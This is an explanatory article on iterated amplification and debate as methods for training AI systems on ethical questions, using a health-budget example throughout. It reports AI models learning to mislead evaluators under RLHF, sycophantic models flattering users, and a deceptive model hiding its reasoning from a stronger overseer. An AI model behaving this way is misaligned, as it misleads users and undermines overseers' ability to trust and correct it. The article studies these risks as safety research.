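# Iterated Amplification and Debate as a method for training AI systems on ethical questions

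## Why ethical questions are hard to train on, and what the method proposes

Iterated amplification and debate are related methods for training an AI system on questions that a person cannot reliably answer or check alone. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones that the current model can answer, and the model then learns from the combined result. In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. They wanted to train models for large technical tasks, such as designing a transit system, and also to teach them what people value. Ethical questions test that second aim.

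Iterated amplification and debate are both meant to address a weakness in training from human feedback, a common way to teach a model what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula.

### Training from human feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to play video games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks. The system then trained to maximise its score from the reward model while the person continued to compare new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand.

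With a language model, pairs of answers take the place of pairs of clips. The reward model gives each answer x a number r(x), and a simple formula turns two such numbers into a prediction:

P(person prefers x to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If x scores 1 point higher, people are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. The score r(x) therefore summarises what the people doing the comparing tend to pick, and nothing in the formula refers to whether x is true or right.

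The method is attractive because people only have to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than producing it. Developers still rely on it where they have no automatic check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of current practice, gives the example of the reasoning model Seed1.5 Thinking. Its developers used verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and a reward model learned from paired comparisons for open-ended tasks. Ethical questions have no verifier, so the reward model scores the answers to them.

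### When the judge cannot see the flaw

When a person comparing answers misses a mistake in one of them, the answer's correctness, the person's approval and the reward model's prediction of that approval no longer match, and training increases only the prediction. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a hypothetical system that maximises users' reported satisfaction because long-term benefit to society is too complicated to measure. Such a system could do well by keeping up false appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways in which training from human feedback can fail when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

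How often this happens in ordinary training is less settled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on reading questions and programming problems. They then paid people to check the output, allowing three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%.

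Those 2024 figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the reading experiments and moved to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The repaired experiment suggests that feedback can teach a model to answer correctly if both the model and its evaluator have the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising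 for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Unlike reading questions, moral advice has no answer key, so the evidence about it is of a different kind. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user's query involved deception or illegality. This figure is not an error rate, since the humans may have been wrong too. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model left people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. Participants still rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, according to the study's 2025 preprint, and a reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to prefer flattery.

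*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work in which approval is misleading. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, yet almost anyone can say whether it is one. A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise when human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared bias does not, and the reward model learns it as part of the goal. The paper is about AI safety research, but its description fits many ethical questions at least as well.

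### Two problems and a health budget

Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, divided the difficulty into two parts in her 2019 slides *Iterated Amplification and Debate*. She presented them at a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, whose recap of the talks (2019) summarises her starting point as the claim that "human feedback is not scalable".

The first problem she raises is that some tasks are too complex to evaluate. One slide plots reward against the strength of the AI system. Up to about human level, the reward a person predicts tracks the actual reward. Beyond that, the two diverge because the system's behaviour has become too complex for a person to judge or perform.

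The second problem is that human values are too complex to specify, even where everyone agrees on them. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell took the principle "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand violates it, but pushing someone to the ground because a car is about to hit them does not. People easily tell such cases apart, but a formal system needs a way to recognise harm and an account of when harm is justified in every situation it might meet. Applying values also depends on getting facts right. A rule that mentions gender is only as good as the system's ability to recognise gender, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, cite commercial classifiers with error rates of 1% for white men and up to 34% for black women.

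Training from human feedback avoids the second problem by asking people about particular cases instead of writing rules. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people's answers will often be unreliable. People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, such as the medicine and law needed to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions take more thought than people have time for. And the correct answer sometimes depends on the community, as when one community expects a person entrusted with money to return at least half of it and another does not. Irving and Askell still hold that a right answer exists in such cases, roughly the one a person would reach without these limits, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

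One question in Askell's slides, how all public health resources should be distributed, raises both problems. Nobody can survey every use of the money, and there is no agreed formula for weighing one patient's gain against another's. The same slide also includes a judgement that almost anyone can make, that saving 20 minutes of someone's life is better than saving 10, all else being equal. The considerations linking that judgement to the larger question form a structure too big for one person to keep in mind at once.

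A smaller version of her question is easier to work with. A health authority has enough money for only one of two programmes. Programme A would give 100 people 10 more years of life each, or 1,000 life-years in total (a life-year is one year of life for one person). Programme B would give 40 people 30 more years each, or 1,200 life-years. Which programme should the authority fund?

### What amplification and debate propose

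Both methods use AI systems to try to turn a question that a person would judge badly into judgements that the same person can make reliably.

Amplification does this by having the person who faces the hard question ask copies of the model smaller questions that would help, then compose an answer from the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the method's two assumptions, that a person can identify clear smaller parts of a task and that a person can do the smallest pieces unaided. Neither is obviously true of ethics. The process also has no outside measure of a good answer. As Christiano and colleagues note in the amplification paper, the standard exists only in how the person decides to combine the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. For the health budget, this means that the person who combines the replies decides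 how much an extra year for one patient counts against an extra year for another, even if nobody poses that as a question.

In debate, two models look for what matters by each defending an answer and attacking the other's, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of an answer whose flaw is too subtle for a person to spot. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but it may be mistaken, so someone has to be able to answer it, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. Askell adds a reason specific to values. Asking people about one case at a time is slow, but a debate can bring out the reason behind a choice, for instance that people put necessary health care ahead of mild entertainment, and that reason covers many cases people then don't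 need to be asked about.

Training is meant to make debaters honest partly through self-play, in which a model learns by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did at the board game Go. No one has to supply a skilled opponent, because the opponent improves along with the player. But self-play takes many games, and Askell could not rule out that teaching human values with the techniques of 2018 would need millions or tens of millions of short responses from people. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed training a judge model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it to decide most of the debates.

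Debate is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. If one debater's probability of winning rises by ten percentage points, the other's falls by ten. Debate differs from ordinary feedback training mainly because a debater gains by exposing the weak point in its opponent's answer, whereas a model that trains alone for approval gains nothing by pointing out the weak point in its own.

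Optimal play is the strategy that wins most often against the strongest opponent, given how the judge decides. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. The first debater can then win only by naming the best destination, because the second debater could beat any other answer by naming a better one. This result depends on the judge ranking correctly. If the judge fell for flattery, the optimal strategy would be to flatter. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their case on a claim about people, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting.

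Paul Christiano had been writing about amplification since 2016. The debate paper, published in May 2018, tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The amplification paper, published that October, tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, with a computer program in the person's place. Neither experiment involved values, although OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the debate paper, listed debates on value-laden questions, with judges whose biases come into play, among the tests still to do. Models at the time could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed in February 2019 using people as debaters instead. They called on psychologists and other social scientists to find out how good people are as judges and whether training makes them better.

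Language models can now fill those roles themselves, but the assumption behind both methods is still unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, wrote in 2026 that splitting a fuzzy task will produce some smaller questions that are also fuzzy, and that experts will disagree about them. Splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They write that it is an open question how far this holds for the research tasks they have in mind.

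## Deciding what counts as a right answer

Judging whether amplification or debate works on ethical questions requires a standard for a good answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give without the usual human limits. Someone would point out the person's biases in a way that helps to avoid them, and the person would have access to all the knowledge in the world and as much time to think as the question requires.

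The health authority is choosing between programme A, which would give 100 people 10 more years of life each, and programme B, which would give 40 people 30 more years each. The right answer is the one its decision-maker would reach after learning everything relevant about the treatments, hearing every argument about how to weigh one patient's years against another's, and setting aside any prejudice about the patients.

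Under this standard, what is right depends on people. Irving and Askell distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in an objective and universal sense, even if most people now alive would disagree. Philosophers dispute whether any actions are good in the second sense. Irving and Askell take no side, because on either view objective goodness is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Training on moral questions therefore has to rely on people's judgements. A drawback is that a model trained on the judgements of a slave-owning society could learn that slavery was wrong only if the people who supplied those judgements would have come to reject it on reflection.

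### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with considered judgements, which are moral judgements made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the outcome. The person then looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either, and keeps adjusting until the principles and judgements agree.

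Suppose the health authority's decision-maker first judges that programme B is better because it adds 200 more life-years. One principle that fits this judgement is to maximise total life-years. But under the same principle, giving one person 60 more years is better than giving 59 people one more year each, which the decision-maker may find unacceptable. The decision-maker could change the principle, for instance by counting each person's first 10 extra years in full and any later years at half. Helping the 59 people would then score 59, and helping the one person would score 35. This change also reverses the original choice, because programme A still scores 1,000 while programme B falls from 1,200 to 800. Alternatively, the decision-maker could keep the old principle and accept that helping the one person is better.

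In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person matches principles to their starting judgements and makes only small corrections. Rawls and Norman Daniels, a philosopher who developed the method further, preferred wide reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may revise any judgement. Daniels added that a background theory needs some independent support. If the only reason to believe that later years of life matter less is that this would favour programme A, that theory adds nothing to the case for A.

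Irving and Askell's standard for a right answer is reflective equilibrium, by which they mean what a person would conclude after considering all the principles and arguments. No one ever does this, and Rawls doubted that anyone could. Philosophers mostly use the term for something they attempt themselves, with the arguments they happen to know.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) described a similar idea long before amplification or debate in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which asked what a superintelligent AI should try to do for humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

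Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured together. The AI would predict this wish and act on it only where people's predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that make a prediction less trustworthy. Spread means that the person's wishes could develop in several directions. Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today, who would find a very distant wish incomprehensible.

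Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. A mild, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also set a lower bar for preventing things than for doing them. He thinks that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

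### Turning long reflection into a procedure

In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview, Irving treated amplification and debate as versions of one vague notion: what a human would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time. He called this a strange definition, since no single person can think for that long. Training needs a version that breaks the thinking into pieces, so that it both defines the right answer and provides an algorithm for finding it.

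Amplification replaces the long thought with a tree of questions and subquestions. In debate, the tree contains every possible argument and counterargument, and good debaters find the path through it that matters most. Nobody explores either tree in full, so the models learn from a small part and have to generalise to the rest. Irving described the complete version as an unreachable limit to aim for.

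This substitution works only if people can explain the reasons behind good answers. Irving said he expects no "magic in decision making", so a very smart person with a better answer should have some way to explain it to him. In Yudkowsky's terms, a debate can reach only conclusions at a short or medium distance, which the judge would accept after enough explanation. This excludes any conclusion that the judge would still find incomprehensible, even if unlimited reflection would lead to it.

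Researchers also cannot run the ideal reflection and compare its answer with the answer from a debate. Irving and Askell point out that any method of aligning AI is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of "aligned". Evidence that the method works has to come from cases where people are already confident of at least part of the answer.

### Where reflection might end

The health example casts doubt on whether reflection leads to a single answer. Two decision-makers could begin with the same judgements and hear the same arguments. If one revises the principle and the other accepts its odd implication, one will fund programme A and the other programme B, and each person's principles will fully agree with their own judgements.

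Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the result could depend on their starting judgements and how they reflected. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, replies that people who reach different conclusions can trace where they diverged and ask whether one of them made a worse decision there. If neither did, he accepts that both views are equally justified. This position is reasonable in ethics but of limited help in training, where each debate between A and B needs a winner.

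The winner of a debate may depend on something as trivial as which argument the judge read first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral cases swayed professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium answer that people can learn about such effects and correct for them. Perhaps they could with unlimited time, but a judge reading a short transcript has much less.

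Reflection could also lead people to terrible conclusions. Someone convinced that morality requires killing at random could keep that conviction and adjust every other belief to fit it. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked whether people might reason their way to something horrible, Irving agreed that this was a worry. He said he would not trust reflective equilibrium if it led to the conclusion that humanity should lock in its present values.

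Irving uses present judgement to check the results of reflection, although the purpose of reflection was to correct present judgement. This check has its own risk, because people who reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them could lock in something mediocre, as a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought discusses. Yudkowsky's lower bar for prevention suggests a compromise, in which a surprising moral argument could be enough to halt a plan but not to start one.

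### Whether a rational self lies beneath the biases

Removing a person's biases reveals their real view only if they have one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who assume that people do. In one experiment they describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money gave the mug a median value of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational because both groups could leave with the same things, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

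Infante and colleagues then imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing settles how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may still take whichever is in front, and they believe this would break no principle of sound reasoning. SuperReasoner is very close to the ideal judge Irving and Askell have in mind, so the argument counts against their standard too.

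How much one patient's years should count against another's could be undetermined in the same way. A decision-maker might favour programme B if it is an existing service facing closure, but programme A if both programmes are new. There may be no further fact or argument to show which reaction is mistaken.

Irving and Askell acknowledge the objection. They quote Sugden's remark that a human is not a "neoclassically rational entity" inside an "error-prone psychological shell", and they warn that reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real people. They answer that debate does not require consistent values, because a conversation that tries to convince a judge makes sense even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. They concede that it is not obvious that debate works under those conditions.

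Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a different defence. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain the idea of correcting someone's preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Even if he is right, structural rationality does not guarantee a unique answer, because SuperReasoner could make his own attitudes fit together by settling on either cake or fruit.

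### When judges still disagree

Even if each person would reach a single answer on reflection, different people may reach different answers. Irving and Askell expect disagreements about good and bad to persist between individuals and between cultures. They mostly discuss aligning a system with one person's values because they consider this already hard.

A judge model trained on pooled verdicts can hide such disagreement. If 60% of judges prefer programme A after hearing the best arguments on both sides, the formula that reward models use gives A a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every judge were torn and chose A 60% of the time, so it doesn't show whether the judges are divided or individually uncertain. A debater training against this judge model does best by always arguing for A, which wins six debates out of ten. The minority's verdicts reduce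 the score gap but don't change the answer, though a different group of judges might favour B.

Rawls's later work suggests one way to reduce the problem. He looked for political principles that people with different religions and moral doctrines could all accept, each for their own reasons. Where such principles exist, a model can learn the shared conclusion even though the judges disagree about the reasons for it.

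In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving also raised the difficulty of deciding whether judges should each reflect fully before voting or vote on the verdict of each debate as it happens. Reflecting first could be disastrous, he said, if the process relies on the wrong person. It also risks leaving out what people learn from each other, which is why people mature together in Yudkowsky's definition. Voting on each debate can produce collective judgements that contradict each other, even when every voter is consistent.

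Suppose the case for programme B holds only if every life-year counts equally and the forecast of 30 extra years per patient is sound. Three judges vote on each claim and on whether both are true.

| Judge | Every life-year counts equally | The forecast is sound | Both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

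The group accepts each claim by two votes to one, but also denies, by the same margin, that both are true. The same three judges could therefore side with the debater defending programme B if they vote on each claim separately, and with its opponent if they vote once on the whole case, even if no one lies.

Reflecting first does not solve this on its own. If Ana, Ben and Chloe hold these views even after unlimited thought, their votes on the separate claims will still conflict with their vote on the combination. A single vote on which programme to fund avoids the contradiction, but it does not show which reasons the majority accepts, and the authority would need those reasons for its next decision. Irving thought the solution was probably some hybrid of the two orders, but said he did not know what it would look like.

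### Relying on a method nobody fully understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, raises a more general worry in his post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, Dai writes, there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that would settle every question. People keep changing their minds as new arguments appear, so they could reach the right answer without ever knowing it. If a debate about ethics stops after a set number of turns, the winner may be the side that happened to be ahead at that point.

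Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how we do both as we learn. Developers might be tempted to train a model to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it scores highest, which is close to training debaters against a judge model. Dai gives this some chance of working out well, but there is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the mental changes that alter their standards. He does not see how anyone could be confident that it is safe to leave these processes out without knowing what they contribute.

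One reader of the post proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they agree with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai answered that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI doing philosophy, but agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge.

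Dai had made a related point to Irving in a 2018 online discussion of the debate paper by Irving and colleagues. He argued that short debates favour answers that have short justifications. Irving replied that one could also describe these as the answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether short debates would give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know".

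### Leaving contested questions open

Irving and Askell respond to these problems largely by arguing that an AI system does not have to resolve every question. They count a system as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty turns out. Where people disagree, it can look for an action that is reasonable on every view, or leave the question to further human deliberation. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but they believe it is usually a safe one, because it leaves the world as it would be without powerful AI. A debater must therefore be able to win by showing that a question is unresolved.

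In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said the assumption behind this plan is that humanity can safely be slow about certain ethical decisions and about its long-term direction. He called this a very strong assumption, though one he believes. He was willing to set aside metaethics and the far future until the most dangerous period of AI development is over. Irving agreed when the interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that waiting requires coordination, because people may have incentives to go ahead with whatever they think best.

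The plan is most convincing for decisions that are hard to reverse and have no deadline, such as whether to fix humanity's values permanently. It fails when circumstances force a choice. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver with failed brakes who must steer left or right around an obstacle. The cafeteria director is under less pressure, but she still has to put something at the front of the counter, and her choice will affect what Joe eats.

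Waiting is not neutral either when the dispute is about something people already do. Dai mentions the question of whether insects deserve moral concern. If they do, any harm that people now cause them continues while the question stays open. Calling inaction safe therefore assumes that the present situation is morally tolerable, which is sometimes the point in dispute.

If the health authority delays until the patients can no longer benefit, it gives up the 1,000 life-years of programme A or the 1,200 of programme B. Looking for an action that is reasonable on every view solves part of the problem, since almost everyone would rather fund either programme than neither. The authority still has to choose between them before the money or the patients' time runs out.

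## Splitting an ethical question into parts: iterated amplification

The health authority's decision-maker cannot reflect indefinitely on whether to fund programme A or programme B. Iterated amplification lets them think with the help of many copies of a model instead.

### The amplification loop

A person, H, answers a hard question, Q, with help from the current model, X. H writes a subquestion, X replies, and H reads the reply before writing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of turns, H writes an answer to Q. Amplify(H, X) denotes this combined system of a person and several copies of the model.

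Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives an example in which X cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. X can, however, explain how to measure solubility and state that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for these facts one at a time can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

The next step is distillation. X trains on Q and H's answer until it can produce that answer, or something close to it, without any subquestions. Then the cycle repeats with the new model:

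X(next) = Distill(Amplify(H, X))

Christiano and colleagues begin with a model that answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X can supply those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns these answers too. Suppose H always asks three subquestions and X copies perfectly. After one round, X answers as one person would. After two rounds, it answers as a person with three helpers would, or 4 people in total. The total is 13 after three rounds and 29,524 after ten. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the limit of this process as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. The finished model may reach the same answers as the tree by a completely different route.

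Because H's time is scarce, models also learn to do H's part of the work. A full system has three modules:

- The Answerer takes a question and gives an answer. This is X.
- The Questioner takes a question and writes subquestions.
- The Checker takes the question, the subquestions and their answers, and produces the final answer.

Christiano and colleagues combine the Questioner and Checker in a single model, H′, which learns to predict what H would do. H answers a sample of questions with X's help while the system records every step. H′ trains on these records, then works with X to answer many more questions, and X trains on the results. These steps run in parallel. H has to keep supplying new examples because X's replies change as X improves. People who use the finished system need only the Answerer.

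The slides *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) describe a variant in which X first proposes an answer and the person asks subquestions to score it. X then learns to earn high scores rather than to copy the person's answers.

### Taking the health budget apart

H might split the choice between programmes A and B as follows.

| Subquestion | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would each programme treat? | Factual | 100 under A, 40 under B |
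| How many years would each patient gain? | Factual | 10 under A, 30 under B |
| How reliable are the forecasts? | Factual | Needs further splitting |
| Is it better to save 20 minutes of someone's life than 10, all else equal? | Moral | Yes |
| Is it better to give the same gain to three people than to two? | Moral | Yes |
| Does a patient's eleventh extra year count as much as the first? | Moral | Disputed |
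| Would choosing A break a promise to B's patients? | Both | Depends on what the authority told them and whether that amounts to a promise |

The judgement about 20 minutes, from Askell's Future of Life Institute slides, helps H only a little. This becomes clear when we match 40 of A's patients with the 40 patients in B. Both groups gain a first 10 years, so those gains cancel out. That leaves 60 people gaining 10 years each under A, and 40 people gaining a further 20 years each under B. Dividing both groups by 20 reduces the choice to whether it is better to give three people their first 10 extra years or to give two people another 20 years on top of the 10 they already have.

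Let w be the value of a later year compared with one of the first ten. The three people's gain is worth 3 × 10 = 30, and the two people's gain is worth 2 × 20w = 40w, so Programme B is better only if w is greater than 0.75. Askell's judgement shows that w is greater than zero, which both sides accept. Splitting the question makes it small enough to think about clearly, but someone still has to decide how much a later year is worth.

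H settles this, openly or not, when combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn value judgements from such choices, and their example of comparing two transit systems shows how easily these judgements can go unnoticed. One branch is about total cost, which sounds purely factual. A few levels down, it includes the question of how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, which depends partly on how much people care about the future for its own sake.

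### The argument that the loop stays safe

The argument for safety works by induction. The first X copies H on simple questions, so it should be as trustworthy as H is on those questions. If X is trustworthy at one stage, a trustworthy H with its help should give trustworthy answers, and a new model that faithfully copies those answers should be trustworthy too. The same reasoning then applies to the next model. For ethical questions, a trustworthy model is one whose answers H would endorse after more thought.

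Iterated amplification assumes that H's own simple moral judgements are good enough to start from. Irving's slides suggest a threshold of reasoning ability and morality above which people can supervise much stronger systems, and below which the method achieves nothing or ends in disaster. He calls this mostly an educated guess and adds that humans seem to be near the threshold.

The amplification step assumes that H does better with X's help and that working together introduces no harmful aims. The improvement can be small, since X still has something to learn if ten copies of it do 10% better than one. The distillation step assumes that X copies H's answers faithfully, including on questions unlike those it trained on. X's training questions must also cover the subquestions that H will ask, and Christiano and colleagues leave that to the system's designer.

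### Experiments with splitting

The 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. In one of its five tasks, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after many shuffles. A program in H's role split the question using the fact that shuffling 2k times is the same as shuffling k times and then k times again. Another task was to find the shortest path through a network. The researchers started with small problems and made them harder whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

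Amplification solved all five tasks. It was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This showed that the loop can be stable without correct answers to the hard questions. But the program always split the problem properly, and the simplest questions came with guaranteed correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

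Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested a recent method related to iterated amplification. Their model first learned to find a route through one room. The researchers then joined rooms together, combined the model's routes through the individual rooms into one longer route, and trained the model on the result. Over 12 rounds they extended this to 13 rooms. When they instead trained the model on its own direct answers to the larger problems, it improved little or not at all. Combined answers were also better training data than direct ones for writing chains of computer commands and for answering questions that require several facts. All these tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could measure the improvement.

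Models that do the splitting themselves are less dependable. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports that 21.6% of model-generated subproblems in mathematics failed at least one formal check. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) had to require a minimum number of subproblems, because otherwise the model stopped producing useful ones during training and went back to attempting whole problems at once. A Questioner for ethics could deteriorate in the same way, and there would be no answer key to reveal it.

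Experiments with people have tested whether H does better with help, but they did not train a model on the results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model split questions into subtasks, fill in the answers it was confident about and leave the rest to a person. Groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help and 64.5% with it. But on questions the same model got wrong when working alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. In amplification, the next X would learn any mistakes H accepted.

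The effect varied widely between subjects. On 120 questions about bias and fairness, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence that splitting might help with moral questions, but Shi and colleagues chose questions with reliable reference answers, which a disputed choice like the health budget lacks.

### Errors that build up

If each question is split into three subquestions, five levels of splitting produce 243 questions at the bottom of the tree. If X answers each of them correctly 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, the final answer will be right about 9% of the time. Starting accuracy made a large difference in Shin and colleagues' experiments. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on the larger problems after training, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

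Asking several copies the same question could help. If three copies vote on each of the 243 questions and make their mistakes independently, the final answer will be right about 93% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models share some. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models. A moral bias that X has learned from H would appear in every copy, so voting would not remove it.

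Christiano answers that ordinary mistakes should make the system less capable without giving it harmful aims. This answer works better for factual questions than for moral ones. If X miscounts the patients in programme B, it makes a factual mistake, but if it gives too little weight to the lives of disabled patients, it is mistaken about what to aim for.

### Whether distillation preserves good values

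Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the copying step in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as that person, but he worries about how quickly this guarantee disappears when the copy is inexact. Tests can show that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but they don't show that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Similarly, even if people cannot tell X's answers from H's, X could still differ from H in any way that people cannot detect.

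Christiano agrees that perfect copying is not plausible, so he relies on two further safeguards. One is a stronger overseer, such as H working with the current model, that can examine the new model's reasoning and spot harmful side effects. The other is a way to find the situations in which a model is most likely to behave badly. He says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Hubinger points out that the first safeguard has a weakness, because a model that has already become deceptive may hide its reasoning even from a stronger overseer.

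In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the problem. They gave models a trait, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. When each new model started from the original and copied examples, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 such runs, it grew in only 12. But when the researchers repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own recent answers, the trait could grow reliably.

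These results favour copying H's answers over training X to earn high scores, and restarting from the original model over continuing with the latest one. The evidence is indirect, since no person took part and nobody split any questions. Copying also does not remove an existing bad trait. In many runs, the trait persisted from one model to the next.

### When the parts do not add up

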